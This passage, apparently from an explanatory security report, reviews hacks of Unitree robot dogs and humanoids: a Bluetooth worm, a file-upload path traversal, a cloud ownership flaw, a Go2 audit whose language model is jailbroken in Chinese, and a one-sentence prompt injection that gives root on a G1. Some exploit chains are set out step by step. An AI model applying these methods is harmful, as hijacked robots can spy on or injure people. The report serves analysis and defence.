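An attacker would start the spread by infecting one robot from a phone or laptop. The program on that robot would scan for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range, contact one and pass the two checks. It would then use the Wi-Fi form to make the second robot save and run a copy of the program, and the second robot would start scanning too. Makris and Finisterre call the possible result a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one person's control.

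An infected robot could also walk to other robots and infect them, so distance would protect robots less than it protects machines that stay in one place. AHA! imagines an attacker who takes over a police robot during a hostage crisis or bomb disposal and walks it back towards other vulnerable robots, infecting them as soon as they come within range.

Even so, a worm would keep growing only if each infected robot passed it on to more than one other, on average. A family with a single robot dog may have no other Unitree robot within Bluetooth range, so an infection there would probably stop. A laboratory, showroom or warehouse with dozens of robots would be much more exposed. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly argues that real spread depends on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

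Such a worm could spread without Unitree's servers, because each robot already contains the shared key. Unitree therefore could not have stopped it with a change to its cloud, which is how it dealt with the Go1's tunnel. It would have had to get new firmware onto each robot, possibly after the worm had blocked updates.

### Unitree's response to UniPwn

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. AHA!'s timeline records that on 20 July the company indicated a fix might take years. Unitree stopped replying that month, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the researchers decided to publish.

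Unitree's public tone changed once the story spread. On 29 September, nine days after publication, the company announced on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would roll them out soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address the flaw. Unitree may have written fixes that it had not yet released, but owners who installed the latest updates in early October were still exposed.

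Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree, like other makers, had ignored earlier disclosures and repeated attempts at contact. He advised owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to turn off Bluetooth. He also said that an owner has to hack the robot to secure it properly, which most buyers cannot do.

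Some of those buyers were public bodies. Makris was worried that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2 that UniPwn could take over. He said the researchers had tried to warn the police before publication, but they had ignored the message.

AHA!'s advisory names no firmware version that fixes the flaw on any of the four models, but Unitree seems to have replaced the shared key on the G1 EDU at about version 1.4.5. The last G1 version on AHA!'s list of tested firmware is 1.4.4. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер, describes flaws found in 2026 that affect versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and require the attacker to obtain a key for the particular robot. This evidence is indirect and does not cover the Go2, B2 or H1.

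### UniBLEed and the chatbot's file upload

Security researcher Olivier Laflamme studied the G1 for about three months and published UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. He found two ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU's Locomotion PC and reproduced the flaws on four robots. According to Хакер, the Locomotion PC controls the camera, speaker and motors, so root access gives an attacker control of the whole robot.

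In one of the attacks, the attacker connects over a network, through the robot's Ethernet socket or Wi-Fi hotspot, and so has to be close by (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*). Programs on the G1 communicate through an internal messaging system called DDS. *CVE-2026-76639* (INCIBE, 2026) describes a bridge that passed messages from the network into DDS without requiring a login, and an encryption key stored where any program on the robot could read it.

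The other flaw was in the service behind the G1's AI chatbot. Users can upload "knowledge" files to this service. It barely checked the file names, and a file name can include a path to a different folder. An attacker could therefore make the service save a file almost anywhere on the computer, a technique called path traversal.

Laflamme used it to place a file in a folder belonging to another service, which runs scripts as root and doesn't check what that folder contains. He then sent messages through the open bridge to restart that service and run the file. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the whole attack takes five DDS messages and no login.

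This attack goes through a chatbot feature, but it isn't a jailbreak, because the language model makes no decision. The harmful part is a file name, which ordinary software handles before the model could use the file's contents, so even a model that refused every dangerous request would not have prevented the attack. A simple check on file names would have blocked this step.

The same feature could in principle be open to prompt injection, a different attack with a different remedy, if the chatbot followed instructions hidden in an uploaded document. Laflamme's finding shows that adding a language model to a robot can also create ordinary security flaws, because the model comes with uploads, accounts and background services that need protecting.

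### The Bluetooth attack and the missing ownership check

Laflamme's other attack began over Bluetooth, and on paper Unitree's defence had improved since UniPwn. Each robot had its own key. A nearby device could ask for that key, but the robot sent it in an encrypted form that only Unitree's servers could open. Laflamme accepted that this was safe in theory. His attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker's device asked the robot for its encrypted key. The robot answered without Bluetooth pairing.
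2. The attacker sent the encrypted key to Unitree's cloud service, as the phone app does during normal set-up. The service opened it for anyone with a free Unitree account and never checked whether that account owned the robot.
3. With the opened key, the attacker passed the robot's Bluetooth login and gained access to the Wi-Fi set-up commands.
4. An oversized Wi-Fi password made the set-up script use a fallback method that copied the text into a settings file without making it safe. This let the attacker force the robot onto his own hotspot.
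5. The robot arranges its programs in memory at random, to make attacks harder. The attacker used the network flaw to find out where the Bluetooth program was.
6. He then sent that program more data than it had reserved space for. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory and caused the program to run his command as root.

The decisive mistake was in the cloud service, which checked that the person asking was a Unitree customer but not that the robot was theirs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attacker as needing neither pairing nor credentials. The demonstrated attack did need an account, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), but anyone could open one for free.

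The key was useful to an attacker even before the final step. One careless server response weakened two of the robot's connections, because the key also unlocked the signalling for the WebRTC link between the robot and the app, according to Laflamme, whom Paganini quotes.

Similar mistakes occur outside Unitree. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher called tokay0 extracted a digital certificate from a Shark robot vacuum and found that it let him send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and gained remote control of the second. Here too, a cloud service accepted genuine credentials without checking which robot they belonged to. The Shark attack could work at a distance, whereas Laflamme had to be within Bluetooth range of a G1. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the fault in its cloud,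 so owners didn't have to install anything.

Laflamme's network attack has a higher official severity score than his Bluetooth attack. INCIBE lists 8.8 for the network flaw and 7.5 for the Bluetooth flaw under version 3 of CVSS, or 8.7 and 7.7 under version 4. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth attack as highly complex, which helps explain its lower score. But according to Paganini, Unitree paid Laflamme more for the Bluetooth attack ($4,000) than for the network attack ($1,000). Unitree's reasons aren't public, but an attack that needs only Bluetooth range and could spread from robot to robot is arguably the bigger worry for a company with robots in many workplaces.

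Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread between two G1 robots in one room, and showed that the first, once compromised, could automatically attack the second. This is stronger evidence than a description of how a worm might work, but it doesn't show how far a worm would spread.

Unlike a UniPwn worm, the UniBLEed worm depended on Unitree's cloud. Each robot had its own key, and the worm needed the cloud to open that key for every new victim. Unitree could therefore stop that version of the worm with a single change to its server.

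### What the July 2026 patch closed

Unitree made that change in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report. Its cloud service now checks that an account owns a robot before releasing the robot's key, so a stranger with a free account can no longer get the key to someone else's G1. Laflamme confirmed that the fix blocks the attack in the form he demonstrated.

As of 27 August, the Bluetooth attack, which exploits faults on the robot itself, was still possible for someone with an account tied to the target robot or with key material obtained earlier. The Hacker News notes that owners could still recover the keys to their own robots. Someone who had stolen an owner's account could presumably do so too. The thief could already connect remotely and use the app's limited controls, but the Bluetooth attack would give them root access.

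The cloud patch did not affect the network attack either, because that attack never used Unitree's servers. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable G1 EDU through its Ethernet socket or hotspot could still take it over. Fixing the network flaw would also hinder the Bluetooth attack, since Laflamme used that flaw to find the right place in memory.

Those repairs required new firmware. Хакер reported on 2 September that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but that it was unclear whether any public release contained them. Modern Robotics later reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and this version reportedly blocks the attack. He had not checked this himself, and the only evidence for the fix so far is Unitree's own claim.

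Unitree handled UniBLEed much better than UniPwn. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. Unitree had told Makris and Finisterre that a fix for UniPwn might take years, but a year later it fixed the worst part of UniBLEed, a comparable attack, within about two months and paid the researcher who found it.

Part of the difference is that a company can change its own server at any time but has to get new firmware onto every robot. Across robots more broadly, Modern Robotics cites a database from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Even if firmware 1.5.5.0 works as reported, a G1 EDU still running version 1.5.2 remains open to the network attack.

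## What did full security audits of these robots find?

Makris, Finisterre and Laflamme each looked for ways into Unitree's robots and published the ones that worked. In an audit, researchers examine the product part by part and report every flaw they find, including ones that attackers may never use. In December 2025, Huang and colleagues, from Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong, published an audit of the Go2 that lists its "Ten Deadly Sins". Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security, had published two papers on the G1 humanoid three months earlier.

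### How the Go2 audit worked

Huang and colleagues divided the Go2 into three layers. One includes the wireless links, sensors and motor controllers. Another includes the main computers, the phone app and Unitree's cloud services. The third includes the sockets for debugging and accessories.

The researchers recorded the Bluetooth messages between the app and the robot and worked out the message format. They took the Android app apart to read its code, intercepted its traffic and sent altered requests to Unitree's servers. They also scanned the robot for open network services and connected a computer to its main board. The table groups their ten findings.

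| Weakness | Findings | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth set-up relies on a shared key and a fixed greeting, and exposes the Wi-Fi password | 3 | Radio range |
| The app accepts any server's certificate | 1 | A network that the owner's phone is using |
| The robot has a default login password | 1 | The robot's local network |
| The language model's refusals fail in Chinese | 1 | The robot's chat function |
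| The app forwards commands from other apps | 1 | The owner's phone |
| The link between robot and owner's account is weak | 2 | Radio range, or the owner's app or its traffic |
| Anyone can read and rewrite the firmware over USB | 1 | The robot itself |

All three Bluetooth findings involve the key that UniPwn also exploited. Makris had posted that key five months earlier, so Huang and colleagues are wrong to call all ten of their weaknesses previously undocumented. They do add that the app uses the same key to encrypt the owner's Wi-Fi password during set-up, so an attacker who records the exchange can read the password and join the owner's network.

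An attacker can exploit the certificate fault if they control the network the phone is using, such as a fake café hotspot. Apps normally check a server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. Unitree's app accepted any certificate, so the attacker could pose as Unitree's server and read or change login tokens and the messages that set up a connection to the robot.

### The default login password

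Huang and colleagues found that the Go2's remote login had a factory user name and a trivial password. Nothing required the owner to change the password, so any device on the robot's Wi-Fi network could log in.

According to the paper, an intruder who did so could alter the programs that control the robot, disable safety systems, install a backdoor or replace the firmware. Some of these steps normally need administrator rights, which the login account presumably has or can obtain. One summary passage in the paper describes this finding as an unsafe Wi-Fi setting, but the detailed description and the results table both describe a login password.

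The password is more dangerous when combined with the Bluetooth key, which also lets an attacker overwrite the robot's Wi-Fi settings. An attacker who missed the original set-up could therefore move the Go2 onto their own network and log in with the password. Huang and colleagues describe the fault behind each step but don't report carrying out the whole sequence.

### Commands through the owner's phone

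Unitree's phone app runs a small web service that passes movement commands and status requests to the robot. Any app on the phone can reach this service, though other devices cannot. A malicious game could scan the phone, find the service and send it a command, and Unitree's app would forward the command without checking where it came from.

The command is easy to forge. Its five parts are a topic, a number for the action, a message number, a priority flag and the details of the movement. An attacker can look up or invent each one, and none of them proves who sent the command.

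The attacker first has to get a malicious app onto the owner's phone, but then does not need to be near the robot. The fault gives the attacker roughly the same control that the owner has through the app. CVE-2026-27510, a later entry on the Go2, describes a more serious fault, in which the robot runs tampered programs as root. This gives an attacker control of the robot's computer as well as its movements.

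### Claiming someone else's robot

When the app asks Unitree's server to tie a Go2 to an account, it sends the robot's serial number and a token that identifies the user. The server accepts the request if it has no owner on record for that robot. Engineers call this "trust on first use".

A claim requires no proof from the robot. The Go2 has no secret of its own to confirm claims with, so anyone who knows the serial number and can imitate the app over Bluetooth can make a valid claim.

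A neighbour could therefore claim a new Go2 before its buyer finishes setting it up, or one that its owner has just reset. Huang and colleagues add that someone who spends a short time within Bluetooth range can collect the necessary messages and make the claim later from anywhere. If the robot already has a registered owner, the attacker would first have to remove that owner's registration.

The process for releasing a robot has a similar fault. A release request needs a valid token from the app but no confirmation from the robot. An attacker who has compromised the owner's app, or who resends a recorded release request, can cancel the registration and then claim the robot. Most owners probably release a robot only when they sell it, so there may be no earlier request to record. An attacker who can send the request can repeat the theft each time the owner reclaims the robot.

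In both cases, Unitree's server did not check whether the sender was authorized to access the robot. Laflamme later found the same kind of mistake on the G1.

### Firmware that anyone with a cable can rewrite

Huang and colleagues copied the start-up software, the operating system and the user data through the USB mode on the Go2's main board, without entering a password. An attacker could put back altered versions the same way.

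Secure boot would prevent this. Each start-up program checks the digital signature on the next one and runs it only if the maker has signed it. The Go2 did not enforce secure boot. A program hidden in the firmware could survive later changes to the Wi-Fi, the account and the password, and Huang and colleagues say that an owner could not verify that the software was genuine. Someone who sells, repairs or borrows a Go2 could have enough time with it to install such a program.

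Reading the firmware can help even an attacker who never touches the victim's robot. The copied files include passwords, control programs and encryption keys. An attacker could buy a Go2, study its files and use any secrets it shares with other Go2s.

### The only jailbreak among the ten findings

The Go2 refused inappropriate prompts in English, but equivalent prompts in Chinese produced unrestrained role-play, insults and other unsafe dialogue. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two languages pass through different filters or different language models. A single model with weaker safety training in Chinese could also explain their examples. The researchers do not report how often the Chinese prompts worked.

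The paper then argues that a jailbreak of this kind could put the robot into an unsafe state, make it ignore safety prompts or override its onboard protections, but none of its experiments shows any of these effects. A model that will insult people in Chinese might still refuse a request in Chinese to make a dangerous movement, because its training may treat rude talk and harmful actions differently.

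The audit's own jailbreak shows only part of what someone could do by talking to this robot. Robey and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues cite, had already made a Go2 carry out physical actions that it refused when asked outright.

### Do the main risks lie outside the model?

Huang and colleagues conclude that "the dominant risks arise not from the model" but from the systems around it. Nine findings concern those systems and one concerns the model, though this ratio depends partly on how they counted. They count the shared key, the greeting encrypted with it and the exposed Wi-Fi password as three findings, although giving each robot its own key would largely fix all three. They count claiming and releasing a robot as two findings, but the jailbreak as only one, however many harmful requests might succeed in Chinese.

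The number of findings also depends on where the researchers looked. Their plan covers ten components, from the Bluetooth link to the accessory sockets. It lists the voice module under sensors but has no separate entry for the language model. A team that spent most of its time on prompts might have found several weaknesses in the model and only one or two in the app. The plan also includes sensors and motor controllers, but none of the ten findings concerns a camera, laser scanner or motor.

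Even a perfect count of flaws would not measure attacks, since one default password could account for nearly every break-in. Rating attacks by severity can also produce a different ranking from counting flaws. In the February 2026 survey of quadruped security, Sabouri rates attacks on six kinds of harm, including injury to people, damage to infrastructure and economic loss. The RoboPAIR jailbreak and direct hijacking of the control commands each get the top rating, "critical", on five of the six. These ratings are one author's judgement, and the jailbroken Go2 never did anything close to critical harm.

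Huang and colleagues' better argument is that the model's refusals cannot stop an intruder who logs in with the default password, so a safe model would not be enough to make the Go2 safe. This argument doesn't depend on counting faults, but it leaves open how much danger the model would still pose after Unitree had fixed the other nine.

### Encryption on the G1

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), published in September 2025, is a long technical report on the G1. A shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), combines that work with the discovery of UniPwn and adds the R1, another Unitree humanoid, to the list of robots with the shared Bluetooth key. Both papers use and recommend CAI, Alias Robotics' own security tool, and the long report ends by calling such tools essential for any organisation with humanoids. The papers'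 broader claims therefore deserve more caution, though this doesn't invalidate their measurements.

Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 uses two layers of encryption on the files that determine which programs it starts. The outer layer uses Blowfish, an established cipher, with a key that was the same on every G1 he checked. Finding the key in the robot's own software took less than 0.02 seconds, so this layer offered almost no protection.

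The inner layer generates a stream of numbers and uses it to scramble the file. Each number comes from the one before it:

Xₙ₊₁ = (a × Xₙ + c) mod 2³²

Here a and c are fixed constants, and "mod 2³²" means keeping the remainder after division by 2³². The G1 takes the top eight bits of each number and combines them with one byte of the file. Anyone who knows the starting number, X₀, can reproduce the whole stream.

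The starting number is calculated from hardware details of the individual robot, using a formula that Mayoral-Vilches could not recover. He also could not identify a further scrambling step, and more than 500 attempts to undo the layer failed. A computer could try all of the about 4.3 billion possible starting numbers, but the researchers had not fully explored that option, and the unknown step would make the right answer harder to recognise.

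The report overstates this result in its abstract and conclusion, which say the shared key lets an attacker decrypt the files without the robot. According to its technical chapter, the inner layer prevents complete decryption. This hardly matters for hijacking, because an attacker could already use UniPwn to get root access to the G1 without breaking the encryption.

### What the G1 sent to Unitree

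On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues captured ten minutes of the G1's outgoing messages just before encryption. They reported that the robot sent a message of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. It contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt, readings from every joint, and a list of its programs and their status.

The G1 connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected automatically after an interruption. Mayoral-Vilches says the servers are in China and found no notice to the owner, request for consent or way to opt out. He argues that this breaks European privacy law, but that is his own legal interpretation, and it would be more convincing if applied to recordings of people than to battery temperatures.

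The evidence that the G1 sends sound and pictures is much weaker. The report's abstract lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter paper that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find a voice program that records continuously without any indicator, and software that can stream video to a cloud service.

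The figures in the report also conflict. Mayoral-Vilches gives transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second for the two servers, but his totals for the ten minutes, 187,378 and 27,301 bytes, work out at only about 2,500 and 360 bits a second. At the higher stated rate, the G1 would have sent one server about 77 megabytes. If the byte totals are right, the robot sent no usable video during the recording, though ten minutes can't show what it does at other times.

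Sending data to the maker gives a stranger no control of the robot, so it isn't hijacking. Someone on the same local network could spy through the robot more easily. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's internal messaging system, DDS, carries sound, video and laser scans without encryption, so that person can collect them just by listening to network traffic. Sabouri cites earlier Alias research that found more than 643 DDS services open to the internet, though some may not have belonged to robots.

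The researchers also ran CAI, which uses a language model to look for security faults, on the G1's own computer and directed it at Unitree's servers. CAI found a private key that any program on the robot could read, and that might have let CAI log in to those servers as a genuine G1. A login without credentials failed, and the researchers chose not to use the key. The test shows that a hijacked humanoid, like a hijacked laptop, can be used to attack other computers.

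### A good grade beside severe findings

Mayoral-Vilches rates the G1's security "B+" overall and describes its weaknesses as minor. The report's next chapter compares using the robot to installing a foreign intelligence platform in one's own building. The conclusion rates the robot's security "B".

A scorecard in both papers credits the G1 with five features, including encrypted settings, passwords that change and no secrets built into the software. It gives the average robot full credit for none of them, but neither paper shows the data behind that average. The G1's credit for having no built-in secrets is wrong, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report two in the same paper, the Bluetooth key and the Blowfish key.

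The grade makes more sense as a judgement of how well Unitree protects its own software. The researchers did not break the inner encryption layer, and the G1's main control program blocked their attempts to watch it run. These measures hinder someone who already has the robot and wants to copy or change its software, but they do not stop a stranger with a phone from gaining root access over Bluetooth.

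### How far the findings apply to other makers

Huang and colleagues expect other walking robots to share the Go2's problems. But they chose the Go2 partly because it is affordable, widely used and open enough to study, and those qualities also make its faults easier to find than those of an expensive, closed machine.

Sabouri drew on 130 publications and compared several makers. The table combines his account with the audits.

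| Robot | Reported protection | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | Shared Bluetooth key, default login password | Hands-on audit by Huang and colleagues |
| Unitree G1 | Shared Bluetooth key in 2025, login password set at each start | Hands-on study by Mayoral-Vilches |
| Boston Dynamics Spot | Separate keys for each robot, certificates, signed firmware | Public documents, cited by Sabouri |
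| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | No authentication on the control channel | CVE entry, cited by Sabouri |
| Xiaomi CyberDog | Default login password | Public information, cited by Sabouri |

Spot, an American robot dog mainly used for industrial inspection, appears to avoid the Go2's worst mistakes. Each Spot has its own keys, so extracting them from one robot wouldn't give access to the others. The operator's device and the robot must authenticate each other, and signed firmware should stop the kind of tampering Huang and colleagues describe.

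But the source for Spot's protections falls in the lowest of Sabouri's three grades of evidence, which covers makers' documents, CVE entries and other material without independent validation. An audit tests whether a product actually works the way its maker's documents describe. The Alias scorecard shows that the G1 would also have looked excellent in a comparison of listed features. Spot is probably harder to hijack than a Go2, but no test in the survey establishes this.

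The Vision 60 and CyberDog are better evidence that basic faults extend beyond Unitree. According to CVE-2025-41108, the Vision 60, an American robot dog, has a control channel that accepts commands without checking who sent them. The CyberDog's default password resembles the Go2's. Industrial robots have had similar problems. Mayoral-Vilches cites an earlier study that found firmware backdoors and ways to bypass the login in an industrial robot controller. He also reports that researchers had catalogued more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020.

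A finding about one Unitree robot doesn't always apply even to another Unitree robot. The G1 runs a password program each time it starts, which Mayoral-Vilches takes as evidence that a fixed password like the Go2's would not work on it. To know whether a fault affects another model, someone has to test that model, and few people have done so. Sabouri counts only "a handful" of directly applicable experimental studies on four-legged robots and names four, including UniPwn and RoboPAIR.

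The need for quick reactions does not explain why some makers leave out basic protection. Sabouri estimates that encrypting each message adds 1 to 3 milliseconds, which a walking robot can tolerate. Setting up a new secure connection takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, which could be dangerous if the link drops while the robot is on stairs. But a robot that resumes its previous secure session can reconnect in under 10 milliseconds.

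Sabouri points to weak outside pressure instead. Carmakers have to meet international cybersecurity rules, and buyers of industrial robots can demand compliance with an established standard. Robot dogs have no security rules or certification of their own, so protection varies by maker, and customers often have to add missing protections themselves.

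## Can a jailbreak lead to control of the robot's whole computer?

The Go2 that Robey and colleagues jailbroke in 2024 could only run its ready-made functions. But in late 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao of DARKNAVY, a security research firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, reported that a single sentence to the language model on a Unitree humanoid could give an attacker root access. They also hijacked the same kind of robot through its radio remote control, so their work is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two routes by one team.

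### From a sentence to root access

The team described the attack in *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu, Xu and Xiao, 2025), a talk given on 28 December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. According to their abstract, one spoken or typed sentence jailbreaks the robot's agent (a language model and the software that carries out its answers) and lets the attacker run commands with root privileges.

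heise online's *Skynet Starter Kit*, a news report on the talk, identifies the robot as the G1 and the model as ChatGPT. It adds that an intruder with this access can intercept the video from the camera in the robot's head. Qu and colleagues call the agent "on-device", although ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. The likely explanation is that the robot runs the software that acts on the answers, while the model itself is elsewhere, as on the Go2.

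The team uses both "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" for this attack. Neither the abstract nor heise online mentions a refusal that the attack had to overcome. If the model wasn't trained or instructed to refuse system commands, it was just following a stranger's order, and "prompt injection" is the better name.

Neither account explains how the model's answer reached the operating system. The G1's agent may have run code written by the model, as the Go2 did. If that code wasn't restricted to a list of approved functions, the robot would have run whatever an attacker could persuade the model to write. Unitree may instead have given the agent a tool for running system commands. The accounts also give no success rate, so it is unclear whether the sentence worked every time or only occasionally.

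### The same robot's radio remote

Users can also control the G1 with a handheld remote that resembles a game controller. Unitree had removed the markings from the radio chip, so the researchers had to work out from the signals how the remote communicated. They used a software-defined radio, which a computer can adapt to many kinds of signal, and some educated guessing. They found that the remote uses LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technique, in the 2.4 GHz band.

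According to heise online, the link had no encryption and extremely weak authentication. The main obstacle was a two-byte value, which has only 65,536 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. In a recorded demonstration, the team steered a G1 without physical access or its pairing password.

The radio attack involves no language model, so it would work even if the model refused every request. It gives the attacker the remote's controls, which are enough to walk a robot into someone, but heise online does not report that it leads to root access. The sentence therefore gave deeper control than the radio attack.

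Unitree told the researchers that it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware. If so, every G1 with the current radio will remain vulnerable to this attack for as long as people use it. By contrast, a software update could stop the agent from running commands as root, though heise online does not report whether Unitree has released one.

This complicates the argument that makers know how to repair ordinary flaws. Engineers have known for decades how to encrypt a radio link, but that doesn't help the owner of a robot whose hardware can't be updated to do it. On the G1, the language-model attack was easier to remedy, because Unitree could have removed the attack's worst consequence without making the model harder to fool.

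Xiao told Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, that a hacker who hijacked a robot's remote could turn the robot on people, who could not simply rush up and cut its power. He may have chosen the remote as his example because it is easy to explain, but he also knew about the attack on the language model.

The team also found ways to get in over Bluetooth and local Wi-Fi. heise online reports that the password for remote access is often easy to work out from the robot's serial number. If this is the login password that the G1 sets each time it starts, it offers little protection against anyone who knows the serial number.

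### Extending the attack over the internet

An attacker normally has to be near a robot to speak to it. Qu and colleagues report that they removed this limit by exploiting a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service. They write that the flaw and the jailbreak together gave them a path to complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its speaker and live camera video.

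The cloud flaw probably let the researchers send text to someone else's robot, and the injection then turned that text into root access. But a shorter version of their abstract attributes the internet takeover to the cloud flaw alone, and claims it only for "any Unitree G1 robot". So it is unclear how much control the cloud flaw would have given without the injection, and whether the full attack worked on other robot models.

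The researchers presumably inferred "any" from the robots' shared design, since they could not lawfully have tested the claim on strangers' machines. The number of robots at risk is also uncertain. According to heise online, the researchers say more than 50,000 G1s have been sold, but Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids of all models in 2025. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), an investment firm's analysis, gives a reported total of more than 37,000 for dogs and humanoids combined. The true number of G1s was more likely in the thousands.

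Unitree's cloud still had a serious fault after the talk. According to Paganini, Laflamme discovered the missing ownership check five months later, in May 2026. Unitree fixed that fault in July, but it may not be the one that Qu and colleagues exploited.

### Did one hijacked robot infect another?

Before the Hamburg talk, Qu and Xu had hijacked a Unitree humanoid at GEEKCON, a security contest in Shanghai. According to a detailed account in Fanatical Futurist's blog post *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), they used only their voices to exploit the agent on an internet-connected robot that cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). The hijacked robot then took less than three minutes to infect a second, offline robot over NFC, the very short-range radio used for contactless payments. A hijacked robot also walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

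The claim about the second robot is hard to trace to anyone who saw it. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* repeats it from Interesting Engineering, which credits the Chinese business news service Yicai. But Yicai's article on the team's work, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), describes a different demonstration and mentions neither GEEKCON nor a second robot. Interesting Engineering may have used another Yicai report. Activant Capital, which cites the South China Morning Post for the stage demonstration, says the attack spread to several robots.

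Descriptions from sources closest to the researchers contain weaker claims. GEEKCON (2025) gave Qu and Xu a special award for using several unknown flaws to hijack robots remotely, but its description of their entry doesn't mention infection or a spoken command. DARKNAVY organises GEEKCON, so the award is not an independent check. The contest's rules forbid sharing details before the maker has fixed a flaw, which may explain why so little is public. Qu and colleagues don't mention infection between robots in their Hamburg abstract either, and heise online describes a botnet of thousands of robots only as a theoretical possibility.

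The reference to NFC may be a misunderstanding. NFC normally works over a few centimetres, so the robots would have had to almost touch. Qu and colleagues use "near-field radios" in their abstract for a group of links that apparently includes Bluetooth and LoRa, and a reporter could easily have taken a similar phrase to mean NFC.

If the infection did happen, an ordinary security flaw probably made it possible. The G1's agent depends on ChatGPT, which the second robot could not reach while offline, so its model could not have been jailbroken. UniPwn could already spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth, although none of these accounts connects it with the contest.

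### Live, recorded and unconfirmed claims

Qiao provides the best eyewitness evidence of a takeover. Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a Yicai reporter. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. On Qu's command, it then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that an attacker first gains remote control and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Qiao does not report which flaw Qu used, so the attack could have relied on the radio, the language model or something else.

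At the Hamburg talk, a modified G1 also punched a test dummy when it heard a code word. The team had changed the robot's motion software beforehand, so the word only triggered an attack they had prepared. A robot hitting something on a spoken command doesn't prove a voice jailbreak, because the command may have played no part in the break-in. The same caution applies to the mannequin in Shanghai.

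| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Takeover of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute | Live, in front of Yicai's reporter; method not stated |
| Control of a G1 by radio | Recording played at the Hamburg talk |
| Punches on a code word | Demonstration at the Hamburg talk; heise online does not specify live or recorded |
| Punching a mannequin in Shanghai | Live on stage, according to second-hand accounts |
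| Root access from one sentence | The team's abstract and heise online's report; neither describes a demonstration |
| Takeover of any internet-connected G1 | The team's abstract |
| Infection of an offline robot | Second-hand accounts only |

The team's claim of root access is still credible, because the researchers have a record of finding flaws in other devices and they presented the work to specialists. But outsiders can't check the claim the way they can check UniPwn, whose discoverers published a working demonstration.

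### The model's obedience or the agent's privileges

Several things had to go wrong for one sentence to give an attacker control of the whole computer. A stranger's words reached the model, and the model acted on them. The agent's software then passed the result to the operating system, which ran it as root. Defenders can focus on making the model less likely to follow such instructions or on changing the design that let its output run as root.

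There is a reasonable case for blaming the model, because it was the only part of the chain that could have understood the request. A microphone picks up anyone's voice, and an operating system runs any command with the right privileges. If the model had refused a stranger's request to run system commands, the attack would have failed.

Taking such commands away from a model also makes it less useful. Programmers use coding agents because they can run commands, and a humanoid that is supposed to learn new tasks may need to write and run its own programs. In another talk at the Chaos Computer Club's Hamburg congress that day, Johann Rehberger presented prompt injections that ran an attacker's code through agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Their makers can confine an agent or ask the user to approve its actions, but an agent that does useful work will still have some power that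 an attacker could misuse, so its judgement about whom to obey matters.

Unitree's design is open to criticism because it gave this power to a component known to be easy to fool. Robey and colleagues had presented their Go2 jailbreaks more than a year before the Hamburg talk. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch, 2025), a presentation for the Black Hat security conference, describes a "universal antipattern", a mistake that recurs across many systems. Untrusted input enters a system, a component open to manipulation (such as a language model) processes it, and a tool acts on the result. To avoid this mistake, a designer has to treat the model's output as if an attacker might have written it.

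Attackers could also get root access through UniPwn's Wi-Fi form and Laflamme's file upload, without jailbreaking a language model. Together with the spoken attack, these cases suggest that Unitree repeatedly let unchecked input reach software with unlimited privileges.

Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer whom Qiao interviewed, offers a possible explanation. Unitree often shipped robots with remote login and low-level controls because these made debugging and rapid development easier. Carmakers usually turn off such functions in finished products. The agent's root privileges may also have been there for developers' convenience and stayed in the product.

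The table compares what each repair would have achieved if Unitree had changed nothing else.

| Repair | What it would have prevented | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse system commands | Root access through conversation, until someone found wording that worked | Exploit other faults in the agent's software |
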